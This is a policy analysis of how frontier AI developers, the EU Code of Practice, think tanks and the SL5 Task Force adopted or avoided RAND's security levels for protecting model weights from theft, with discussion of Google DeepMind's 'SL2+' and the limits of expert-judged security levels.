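Differences in infrastructure are another reason to choose goals over measures. Google only hints at this reason when it cites its Secure AI Framework (its general approach to protecting AI systems) and the security infrastructure its products share. Some of RAND's measures suit a company that buys its security from others. SL1, for example, includes cloud providers' data centres and commercial tools for managing access, but Google is itself a cloud provider and builds many such tools. If Google followed the list literally, it might have to replace a good system with a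 worse one.

Measures also become outdated quickly, and Google expects its own to "evolve substantially". RAND's lists, for example, rely on one version of the American government's zero trust model and include confidential computing only "when available". RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly within a few years.

The case against Google's approach also starts from RAND, which says in its conclusion that the levels are meant to help in "calibrating between security measures implemented and security outcomes". If a company adopts the outcomes without the measures, neither the company nor readers of its framework can use the scale for that purpose.

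Google doesn't offer a test in place of the measures. Google DeepMind says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and "other kinds of assessments", but it doesn't say what result would show that a model's weights had level 2+ protection. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In the framework, this requirement applies to safeguards on how people use the model, and there is no similar requirement for theft.

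All three reasons in Google's favour support its freedom to replace one measure with another, but they don't explain why it shouldn't say which of RAND's measures it uses and which it has replaced. Google could do this without helping a thief. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that its staff need a second person's approval to access the weights, and a thief would learn from this mainly that the weights are harder to steal. The EU Code takes a middle course by letting companies substitute their own measures but requiring them to justify the choice to the regulator.

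### One measure under each approach

RAND lists a second person's approval as a measure at SL3. If an engineer at a company that claims level 3 security found that she could download the weights on her own, she would know that this measure was missing.

If the company had promised to follow RAND's measures, her discovery would show that it had broken that promise. An auditor could confirm this by trying to get the weights with a single account and checking the access log. Ordinary readers couldn't run these checks, but they would know what the company had promised and what to ask. An auditor might still find the rule in force and miss that colleagues approve each other's requests without reviewing them.

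If the company had promised only the goal, her discovery would prove very little. The company could reply, perhaps correctly, that its monitoring would catch her before she got the file out. An actual theft would be better evidence, but a system that can "likely" stop insiders could still fail sometimes. Google's wording on this point is weaker still. Level 3 "may include" measures against unilateral access, so readers can't tell whether Google considers them necessary.

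A published test would give readers some evidence while leaving the company free to choose its defences. The company could hire a team, give it the engineer's account and a few months, and report whether the team got the weights out. If a skilled team failed, that would be decent evidence that the company could stop an insider, whether or not it required a second person's approval.

### When matching other models is enough

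A model can reach a misuse threshold and pass Google's review without Security Level 2+. Version 3.1 of the framework keeps the rule from version 3.0 that lets Google judge a model's security adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches the security of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". The same alternative applies at levels 3 and 4.

Google DeepMind has tightened only the wording around the rule. It has removed the words "for example", which used to introduce all the conditions, so a model must now meet conditions on both deployment and security.

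The matching rule has a sensible rationale. It fits Google's view of security as a collective-action problem. Without some flexibility, Google might also have to stop work on a model because of a small gap in its defences while comparable models elsewhere had much larger ones.

The rule is very loose, however, because the framework doesn't specify which other models Google must match. Suppose three other models are about as capable as Google's, and their security is roughly SL1, SL2 and SL3. Google could say it had matched "other models" by reaching SL1, or it could hold itself to SL3. The framework also doesn't require the other models to belong to other companies, so on a literal reading Google could compare a new model with one of its own.

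Google would also have trouble making the comparison. Most developers publish little about how they protect their weights, and if a company publishes only its goals, Google has nothing to compare its own security with. Google might learn more through private exchanges, but then outsiders couldn't check its conclusion. The matching rule therefore needs a common standard of the kind Google DeepMind has called for, which the goals-only footnote removes.

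The framework does not require Google to publish which route it used. If Google released a model after judging the model's security adequate by comparison, readers of the framework could easily assume that the model was secured at Level 2+.

### GovAI's assessment and the report on Gemini 4 Argon

The article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update a "meaningful improvement" and welcomes 2+, especially because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. The article gives its author's own view, not an official GovAI position. Its main criticism is that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement. Google says it will involve outsiders "as needed", without saying when, in what role or with what information. The new governance section doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The article doesn't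 discuss the footnote or the matching rule, but both make the problem worse because they leave Google to judge whether it has reached a level and whether it needs to.

A report on a particular model could fill some of these gaps. In October 2026 Google published one for its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, alongside a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the report is 217 pages long and that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". He found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

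If Google treats Argon as having reached one of the misuse CCLs, its framework requires either 2+ or a judgement that some other level of security is adequate. Outsiders would learn most if Google disclosed which of the two it chose and, if it chose the second, which models it used for comparison. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external safety testing, which can show how dangerous a stolen model would be but not how hard it would be to steal.

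## How industry bodies, think tanks and contractors spread the levels

Google DeepMind could have taken its first rough equivalents to RAND's levels from the interim report, which was already public. But staff at frontier developers had also been commenting on RAND's drafts, and this is the earliest way the levels could have reached the companies.

### The companies' own staff

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 18 were current or former staff of frontier AI companies: eight senior information security staff, six other senior staff, and four independent experts who had previously worked at one. Another six worked on national security in government. RAND doesn't say which companies the interviewees came from. It added acknowledgments when it revised the report in June 2024, but these list names without employers.

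Some of the employers appear in other documents. Jason Clinton was Anthropic's head of information security. The acknowledgments of a later draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), list Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables as former chief information security officers of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, respectively. Both seem to have held those jobs while RAND was writing its report.

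RAND therefore had advice from security chiefs at both developers that later named its levels. This is stronger evidence of contact than of influence, because neither company's framework records who suggested using the levels. The timing adds little evidence of influence, since Anthropic had the closest documented contact with RAND's authors in 2023 but didn't name a RAND level until 21 months after the final report.

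### A RAND president among Anthropic's trustees

RAND and Anthropic were also linked through RAND's president, Jason Matheny, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists among the Trust's first five trustees. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Matheny also co-wrote RAND's interim report. Around the time it appeared, he had a say in who would oversee a company that was drawing on RAND's advice. He left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a statement reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano, whom RAND thanks in its final report, stayed until April 2024, when he took a job at the US AI Safety Institute.

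Matheny's position on Anthropic's Trust gave him a chance to promote RAND's ideas. Anthropic mentions "nation-state level security" as something the Trust could make the company's leaders put ahead of being first to market. But Matheny had left more than two years before Anthropic named SL4. Google DeepMind, where the Trust has no role, had also used RAND's numbers long before then.

RAND says gifts from "RAND supporters", whom it does not name, paid for the 2024 report. It lists Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as one of several sources of funding for a 2025 study of how to strengthen developers' security. RAND says it started that study independently and that donors have no influence over its findings.

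### Dan Lahav's company

Dan Lahav is a more direct link, since Anthropic named him in September 2023 as one of the authors whose draft had shaped its security measures. His company, then called Pattern Labs and now Irregular, presents the report by Nevo and colleagues on its website as its chief executive's work with RAND, and suggests that developers' security teams use the report to update their plans.

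Irregular, a security contractor, has an obvious interest in promoting a scale that its own chief executive helped write, since a client that wants to reach SL3 might well hire someone who knows what the authors meant by it. That doesn't show that Irregular's clients adopted the levels on its advice. The SL5 draft offers firmer evidence of contact, because Thiergart and colleagues thank Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, in it alongside security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

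### The Frontier Model Forum's different vocabulary

The Frontier Model Forum's general guidance on security doesn't use RAND's levels, although the Forum seems the natural body to turn them into an industry standard. It is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices draws on members' publications and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends encrypting weights, monitoring for insider threats, and "quorum-based" operations, in which at least two administrators must cooperate on a critical task. RAND recommends much the same at SL3, but the brief refers readers to ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST publications, not to RAND. The brief also doesn't rank attackers, so a company could follow all its advice without deciding which ones it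 needs to defend against.

The Forum's series on putting safety frameworks into practice was another chance to spread the levels, but its technical report on mitigations (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) leaves out organisational security and concentrates on safeguards in models and the systems around them.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that the novelty of frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices" (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He named penetration testing, access controls and continuous monitoring among the controls that matter. This view is sensible for RAND's lower levels but much harder to apply to SL5, for which RAND thought standard methods would not be enough.

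Four of the Forum's six members name no RAND level in their frameworks. The Forum set out to document "consensus approaches", so it would have had trouble recommending a scale that most of its members avoid. Members may use RAND's terms in the Forum's private channel for sharing threat information, but nobody can have learned the levels from the published guidance.

### METR's comparison and its example

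METR spread RAND's levels through two documents, in different ways. In its comparison of safety frameworks, METR shows anyone drafting a new framework how Google DeepMind uses the levels, but gives the alternatives equal publicity.

METR's example framework goes further by recommending SL3 to any developer that adapts the text. The EU's drafters took the level from RAND, and METR took it from them. Developers don't seem to have followed, since none of the twelve companies in METR's comparison has made SL3 its general minimum.

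### RAND's authors take the levels to Washington

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, also used the scale to argue for government action. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo urged the White House to lead a national effort to make SL5 possible. The government would first study whether a data centre could reach that level, then build small pilot sites, and finally full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. Intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. Nevo wanted the country to have the tools ready, whether or not developers used them at once.

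He also used the scale to criticize Google DeepMind, which had adopted it. The company had chosen SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties, and he pointed out that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had named no level, so he could only object that it had made no concrete commitments.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 Security Level 2+ addresses almost exactly these two gaps. Nevo's criticism came first and may have contributed, but Google didn't credit him, and the EU Code is another possible source.

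RAND followed with a longer study of what government and industry could do, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Mitch and colleagues compared the rules that make other American industries invest in security, such as the rules for nuclear power stations, chemical plants, the electricity grid and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community between January and March 2025. They did not survey how well developers protect their weights.

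The interviewers used RAND's levels and controls as a reference point when they asked which measures developers found hardest and where government could help. Answers that used RAND's terms are therefore poor evidence that the interviewees' organisations had adopted the levels or controls. Few interviewees worked for AI developers at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

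Mitch and colleagues concluded from the other industries that a scheme needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a means of enforcement. Weakness in any of these can undermine the rest. The electricity industry's own body set voluntary rules for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave the body power to impose penalties. Some of the payment card scheme's approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

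They then set out four options for AI:

| Option | How it would work | Expected level of security |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new federal institute inspects developers of high-risk models and can fine them or suspend their operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass a security assessment before agencies can use their AI | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies members and can withdraw the certificate | Medium-low |
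| Voluntary collaboration | Government shares intelligence and expertise, and developers choose their own practices | Low |

Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option over the others. They think the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become and how far policymakers trust market incentives. RAND's scale has no outside body to decide whether a company has met a security requirement, and any of the first three options would provide one. But they leave the detailed controls for later, so they don't propose making SL3 or SL4 the legal standard.

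It also shows which sources developers were using in 2025. Between them, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on RAND's report, NIST's catalogue of controls, SOC 2, an ISO standard for AI management, and guidance from the National Security Agency and the Cloud Security Alliance. Even RAND's own researchers saw its report as one reference among several.

### The task force for SL5

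The SL5 Task Force, the most ambitious attempt to put a RAND level into practice, came from outside RAND. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it incubated the Task Force. Lisa Thiergart, who had led work on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran it with Philip Reiner, the Institute for Security and Technology's chief executive. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes it as a project within a tax-exempt non-profit but does not name a funder.

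The Task Force started in March 2025. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, Thiergart (2025) said it had around 40 people. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100, including engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Thiergart is now chief executive of Security Level 5. MATS, a research training programme, describes it in *Lisa Thiergart* as a technology lab she founded, and says her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

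The aim is to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer should be able to put SL5's restrictions into effect within six months of deciding to, but wouldn't have to follow them immediately. The work has to start early because some facilities and chips take years to design.

In her talk, Thiergart used RAND's scale to summarise where the industry stood. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and others were much further behind. She made clear that this was her own estimate and that nobody had published such figures, so the audience could not check it.

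### From RAND's sketch to a set of controls

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026 as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of controls. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them for a particular purpose. For example, NIST requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation decide which actions. The SL5 overlay requires this approval for operations on protected models and the keys that encrypt them, and at least one of the two must hold the highest internal clearance for work on the weights.

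Several of RAND's broad requirements become much more specific in this way.

| RAND's SL5 benchmark | Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard |
|---|---|
| A completely isolated network | No connection to outside networks, and separate "Weight Enclaves" within the network for machines that use the weights |
| Strict limits on moving data out | Hardware that caps the flow from each enclave; larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media |
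| Supervised access for everyone | Two authorised people present at all times, and an escort for anyone without the highest clearance |
| Extremely reliable suppliers | Approved supplier lists, checks for counterfeits, and tests on a sample of AI chips before acceptance |
| Protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence | Rooms that follow parts of the US standard for handling sensitive intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks |

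The cap on outgoing data shows how the standard is supposed to work even after other defences fail. Thiergart and colleagues don't fix a speed, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long the developer wants theft to take. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and the developer wants a thief to need five years. The cap would have to be

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{5 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 51{,}000 \text{ bits per second},$$

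roughly the speed of an old dial-up modem. If a word fragment takes about 32 bits, some 1,600 fragments could leave the enclave each second. That is enough for about thirty copies of a model writing 50 fragments a second each, and far too little for a company with thousands of AI researchers at work.

The standard therefore suggests sending less data out of the enclave. A developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from the output, send only combined results, or have the strongest model write a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. If the necessary output is nearly as large as the weights, the cap no longer works and the developer needs another defence.

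The standard does not cover public access to models, a problem RAND had left unsolved at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues focus on a company whose models do its AI research, where they expect more and more of a model's value to come from internal use. This narrower scope makes SL5 more achievable, but a developer that also wants to sell access to the model must still solve the problem RAND left open.

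In other respects, the standard goes further than RAND's 2024 report. It aims to prevent sabotage and protect research ideas, for which RAND produced a separate set of security levels in 2026. It also requires developers to screen outside data for material meant to corrupt a model, although the standard acknowledges that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker. "SL5" in the standard therefore covers more than RAND's SL5, and a company that claims to have reached it should say which definition it means.

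Staffing is an equally difficult problem. Thiergart had argued in her talk that government clearances were too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign citizens in technical jobs. She also doubted that engineers would move to remote sites. The standard addresses these problems with a private clearance scheme and by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to the isolated network. It describes the scheme as the strongest a private company could feasibly run, but leaves open whether it is strong enough without government help.

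Version 0.1 of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company could follow all of it and still fall short of SL5. It also makes the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, responsible for approving the company's secure facilities. That may be practical for a first draft, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's judgement about one of the most important parts of the system.

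### Which developers take part

Thiergart and colleagues thank 19 people in a list they describe as unfinished, and note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document. Four work for Anthropic, including Clinton, who is now its deputy chief information security officer. Another is Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Three others used to hold senior security posts at Google or Google DeepMind, but nobody is listed as a current employee of Google, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

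Clinton, Bolina and Venables also appear in RAND's acknowledgments, which shows some continuity between the two projects. But the Task Force started too late to have prompted Google DeepMind's first use of RAND's levels. It could more plausibly have influenced Anthropic's decision to name SL4, which came eleven months after the Task Force started and a few weeks before the Task Force published its draft. However, Anthropic quoted RAND directly when it explained its new policy.

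OpenAI's head of security contributed to a standard named after RAND's top security level, but the company's published frameworks don't mention RAND. Its security staff evidently know RAND's terms, so unfamiliarity can't explain the omission.

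## Why developers came to share an outside vocabulary

OpenAI's security staff know RAND's scale, but OpenAI doesn't name its levels, so familiarity alone can't explain why Google DeepMind and Anthropic do. An explanation must also account for why ten developers name no level, and why Google DeepMind and Anthropic both adopted RAND's level numbers without its security measures.

There are at least six plausible explanations, and more than one could be true of the same company.

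| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND had no competitor | Developers that want graded security use RAND's scale once it is available | Developers that want grades write their own |
| Developers helped to write it | The companies closest to RAND adopt it, and do so first | Close contact without adoption |
| Policymakers can compare promises without seeing defences | Developers publish the level each model has reached | Numbers only in plans and recommendations |
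| Developers expected regulation to use it | Adoption follows the EU drafts and matches their level | Adoption before the drafts, or after the EU dropped the number |
| Security pays only if rivals match it | Developers use the numbers to say what the whole field should do | Developers use the numbers only for themselves |
| Naming a level costs little | Many adopters, few of which promise the measures | Few adopters |

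### A scale without a close rival

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind says it uses RAND's scale because it still considers it "the most useful reference in this area" for the risks of AI research. It says it uses the scale "at present", so it may switch if something better appears.

RAND names three schemes older than its own scale, each with concrete requirements for a narrower field: ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic equipment, and SLSA for software supply chains. Like RAND's scale, the industrial standard grades its levels by attacker, from people who cause a breach by accident to skilled groups with extensive resources. But its requirements are for factories and power stations, and an AI developer would have had to work out how to apply them to a file of weights.

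The chairs who drafted the EU Code of Practice also used one of RAND's levels, SL3, apparently because no official body had an equivalent. They don't give this reason, but in the European Commission's third draft they said they would take account of standards or metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations, and RAND is neither. They also expected that the Code might serve only as a bridge until Europe had a harmonised technical standard.

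The lack of a rival explains why a developer looking for an outside scale would choose RAND's, but not why it would want an outside scale. G42 wrote its own numbered levels, and Anthropic relied on its own until 2026. Google DeepMind also had its own levels until February 2025, when it gave them up. In its announcement, it said only that it had "drawn on wider research" to revise the levels, and didn't mention RAND.

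### Did developers expect regulators to use the levels?

The sociology paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) illustrates them with WNET, an American public television station. WNET relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it was under coercive pressure to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy competitors, especially when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from a shared profession, whose members take the same ideas from one employer to the next. Consultants have a similar effect when they recommend the same few models to every client, as WNET's did.

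The EU was the most likely source of coercive pressure to use RAND's levels, but most of the dates are too early for that pressure to explain developers' choices. Google DeepMind first gave RAND equivalents for its own levels in May 2024. Six months later, the first draft of the EU Code still invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2024). Google DeepMind could therefore hardly have been anticipating the EU's choice. Anthropic had also cited RAND's report a month before that draft.

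The EU's plans are harder to rule out as a reason for Google DeepMind's full switch to RAND's numbers. The switch came on 4 February 2025, less than seven weeks after the second draft had proposed SL3 as a minimum, and Google may have heard about the proposal earlier, at the drafters' workshops with providers. But a company preparing for an SL3 requirement would presumably have chosen SL3, and Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks. It may have hoped to persuade the drafters that SL2 was enough, but there is no direct evidence of that.

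The final Code dropped the drafts' SL3 requirement in July 2025. Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore could not have been preparing for that requirement when Google DeepMind kept RAND's numbers in its September framework and Anthropic first named SL4 the following February. The Code still mentions RAND's report as an example of guidance, which gave both companies a mild reason to keep using the report's terms.

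The EU may have dropped SL3 as part of a general retreat from fixed targets rather than as a judgement on RAND's scale. The European Commission's second draft contained many numerical targets, including a suggestion that 80 per cent of the evaluations a company relied on for the highest tier of risk should be state of the art. The third draft removed these performance indicators but kept SL3, and the final text removed SL3 as well. This sequence is consistent with a general retreat but doesn't establish the motive.

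### Copying rivals and sharing advisers

Developers read one another's frameworks. Google DeepMind lists the documents that inform its own, including Anthropic's policy updates, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, METR's comparison and the Frontier Model Forum's reports. AI security is also uncertain enough for developers to feel strong pressure to imitate one another. If they were copying Google, RAND's numbers should have spread to other companies after May 2024.

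That had not happened by December 2025, although most companies had converged on capability thresholds and Microsoft's framework shared some wording with Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic is the only developer that may have borrowed a recommendation from another. It recommended SL4 for models that automate AI research a year after Google DeepMind did. But it also recommended SL4 for models that help to create new and far deadlier weapons, and it can't have copied that from Google DeepMind, which has no separate threshold for such models.

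Normative pressure would come through the security specialists whom RAND consulted. One of RAND's advisers was Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's former security chief. The company lists him among 33 people who made "substantial contributions" to its February 2025 framework, which adopted RAND's levels. This puts him close to the decision, but he may have worked on another part of the framework, and the list doesn't show who proposed switching to RAND's levels.

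It would be easy to read too much into the fact that both adopters had security chiefs among RAND's advisers. Suppose the 14 frontier-company employees whom RAND interviewed came from five of the twelve companies with frameworks, and that talking to RAND had no effect on adoption. If two of the twelve then adopted the levels at random, the chance that both would be among the five is

$$\frac{5}{12} \times \frac{4}{11} \approx 0.15.$$

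If RAND had spoken to staff from eight of the companies, the chance would be 42 per cent, so coincidence is quite possible. Companies don't choose their frameworks at random, but with only two adopters the pattern is weak evidence under any model of how they choose.

The order of adoption doesn't favour this explanation either, because Anthropic had early contact with RAND's authors but was the second to name a level. Contact probably made the scale familiar and easier to trust, but companies seem to have needed another reason to use it in public.

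### Experts who write rules for others

A related idea from political science, the "epistemic community", helps to explain the EU drafts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging knowledge, and a practical project. Haas argues that governments facing technical uncertainty turn to such networks for advice and may delegate decisions to them.

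*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reports that most later research applied the idea of an epistemic community narrowly to scientists. Haas's definition is broader, and the specialists around RAND's report meet much of it. They generally regard the theft of powerful models as a danger to the public, think that defences should depend on the attacker's resources, and want developers to prepare early. They agree less on how to judge whether a defence works. RAND's experts disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5, so this community is least united on how to defend against the strongest attackers.

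The EU delegated the drafting of its Code to experts, much as Haas would expect. Its AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests, and the chairs' second and third drafts used SL3. METR then put SL3 into its example framework. These outside experts thus adopted RAND's numbered levels more readily than most companies did when writing their own rules.

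Haas's theory explains this difference better than a general tendency to copy does. But a simpler explanation, that the experts would not have to pay for SL3, fits equally well.

Haas also describes a limit to experts' influence. He cites G. John Ikenberry's study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters removed from politics. If industry pressure contributed to SL3's removal, that loosely fits Ikenberry's finding.

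Numbered levels appeal to rule-makers because they are easy to compare. *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the legal website datenrecht.ch, summarised the security commitment in the Code's third draft in one line, as measures that at least meet RAND's SL3 target. The final Code's security objectives and permitted substitutes take longer to summarise.

That explains why policymakers would want the numbers, but it is less clear that developers adopted them for the same reason. A company that wanted outsiders to compare its security with its rivals' would publish the level each of its models had reached. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't promise this. Anthropic comes closer, since its Risk Reports are supposed to discuss, where relevant, whether the company meets its own recommendations for the industry.

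### A common unit for the whole field

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use RAND's levels to recommend security standards to the industry. Google DeepMind recommends them as minimums for the whole field, while Anthropic names SL4 only in its industry recommendations and describes its own plans in terms of ASL-3. This would make sense if both companies wanted rivals to match their security. Anthropic could hardly ask Google to meet "ASL-4", a standard that Anthropic controls and has never fully defined, but a competitor can more easily accept a level set by an outside organisation.

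The timing at Google DeepMind supports the same explanation. It replaced its own levels with RAND's in the same version of its framework that first recommended to other developers a level for each threshold. Google DeepMind also called for "common industry standards" in the announcement, so its motive is stated, whereas Anthropic's reason for using an outside number is inferred from where it put SL4.

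The wish for a common unit explains why the level numbers appear in advice to the whole field. But companies that want to match one another's security also need to agree on what each level requires. Both adopters set RAND's measures aside, and they haven't set common requirements through the Frontier Model Forum, whose published guidance doesn't use the levels.

Naming a security level requires little of a company, which helps explain why developers cited RAND's levels but left out its measures. A company can recommend SL4 to everyone without buying any hardware, and a shortfall is harder to prove when the measures aren't listed. Google DeepMind keeps further flexibility by saying that it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold.

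Even so, naming a level has drawbacks, which is probably why only two of the twelve companies have done it. Google DeepMind argued that levels above 2+ would hold back innovation too much. A specific level is also easier to criticize, as Sella Nevo's criticism of Google DeepMind's SL2 showed.

### Why the others stayed outside

The other developers did not necessarily reject RAND's scale. Some may never have seriously considered it, and their reasons mostly have to be inferred.

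OpenAI came closest to giving a reason for not using RAND's levels when it called AI-specific security standards "nascent" and listed the general standards it already followed. Customers and auditors recognise ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and a company that has paid for them may see little use for a scale that nobody certifies. These certificates don't prevent a company from also using RAND's terms, since Anthropic holds several and still refers to SL4.

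Open release is a better explanation for why Meta didn't name RAND's levels, since Meta has often published its weights and so has less use for the scale. But Meta could still have named the levels and made an exception for open release, as Google DeepMind does.

Legal caution is harder to test because companies rarely admit to it. California's penalties for breaking a published framework can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI left RAND out in April 2025, months before the law took effect. Anthropic named SL4 after the law was in force, but put it in the industry column, where it creates much less of an obligation for Anthropic. That placement fits the legal explanation, though Anthropic's published reason for separating the columns is competition.

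A commitment to a numbered security level could also last longer than a company expects. Under the European Commission's second draft, a signatory would have had to keep protecting a retired model for as long as the law still classed it as a systemic risk, so taking the model off the market would not by itself have ended the cost of SL3.

All of these companies, including the two adopters, probably want to keep their discretion. Google DeepMind does so with exceptions, Anthropic with a separate column for the industry, and OpenAI by leaving its standard for Critical models unwritten until it needs one. A company that already has discretion gains little from naming a level, unless it wants to persuade its rivals to meet the same one.

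## Objections to RAND's levels as the industry's reference

If a developer wants its rivals to match its security, it needs a scale they will accept. There are serious objections to RAND's scale, and RAND's own authors raised several of them.

### Expert judgement without tests

RAND based its levels largely on expert opinion. Its claim that a system meeting the SL3 benchmark would "likely" stop ten professionals is a forecast, since RAND did not build such a system and hire ten professionals to break in. Nevo and colleagues also found that the experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. A company that adopts nine-tenths of the listed measures therefore can't be sure whether the missing tenth matters. A company that keeps RAND's goal and chooses its own measures, as Google does, has the same problem.

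This objection is weak for the lowest attacker classes. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks occur every year, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. Fewer OC3 cases are known, he said, but still enough for a decent understanding. He described "huge uncertainty" about the two highest classes.

RAND collected evidence that attackers use particular routes. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018, exploiting flaws that had been public for years in systems whose owners hadn't updated them. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Cases like these are good evidence that prompt updates matter, but they don't do much to establish how much safer a company becomes by completing the whole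 list for a level.

Known attacks are also a biased sample, because the best ones stay hidden for a long time. In 2019 a group reportedly sponsored by Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a software supplier, and used its updates to plant backdoors at 18,000 organisations. The group then installed malicious software at more than 200 of them. It had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed, and a count of known breaches during that time would have included none of these organisations.

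Developers could test the lower levels directly, since RAND defines its attackers by people, time and money. A company that claimed SL3 could hire several teams of OC3 size to steal its weights. If $n$ independent teams all failed, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, would be

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

One failed attempt rules out almost nothing, since $p_{\max}$ is still 95 per cent. Ten failed attempts lower it to about 26 per cent and would cost up to $10 million on RAND's OC3 budget. A frontier developer could afford that, although hired testers would not blackmail an engineer, as real criminals might. OC5 attempts have a budget of a billion dollars each, so nobody will run even one as a test. Expert judgement is the best available guide at that level, and companies that cite SL4 and SL5 should include the doubts of the experts who helped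 define them.

### Is SL5 necessary, impossible or both?

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Some people think a developer will need it once AI makes AI research about ten times faster, while others doubt any measures could achieve it.

"Ten times faster" can mean that AI progress itself speeds up tenfold, or only that the company has the equivalent of ten times the research labour. The extra labour might speed up progress much less than tenfold if computing power is short. But a model that did the work of nine-tenths of a leading laboratory's staff would be worth a top-priority operation in either case.

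A reasonable target for such a model would be that a top-priority attempt by a leading state should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. RAND's definition gives no such figure. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations. The target is also less reassuring than it sounds. If three states tried separately, and their chances were independent, the probability that all three failed would be between

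$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9^3 \approx 0.73.$$

A developer could meet the target against each state and still have a 27 to 49 per cent chance of losing its model.

Sceptics reply that no set of measures could achieve even this for a file in constant use, and some of what Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris supports them. Several layers of defence work well against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but much less well against one with 50 or 100. RAND wants eight independent layers at SL5. If a state had a 90 per cent chance of getting through each layer, it would have a 43 per cent chance of getting through all eight.

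States may also know methods of attack that nobody else has discovered. Differential cryptanalysis, which breaks most of the ciphers designed before it, became public in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known of the method since the mid-1970s, and that the US National Security Agency already knew of it then. Anyone who designed a cipher in the intervening years without knowing the method would probably have produced one that the agency could break.

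Companies might also reject SL5 as impractical, because complete isolation and tight restrictions on suppliers would severely disrupt their work. Managers might instead install weaker protections and call them equivalent. Safety frameworks that name a RAND level without adopting its measures allow this.

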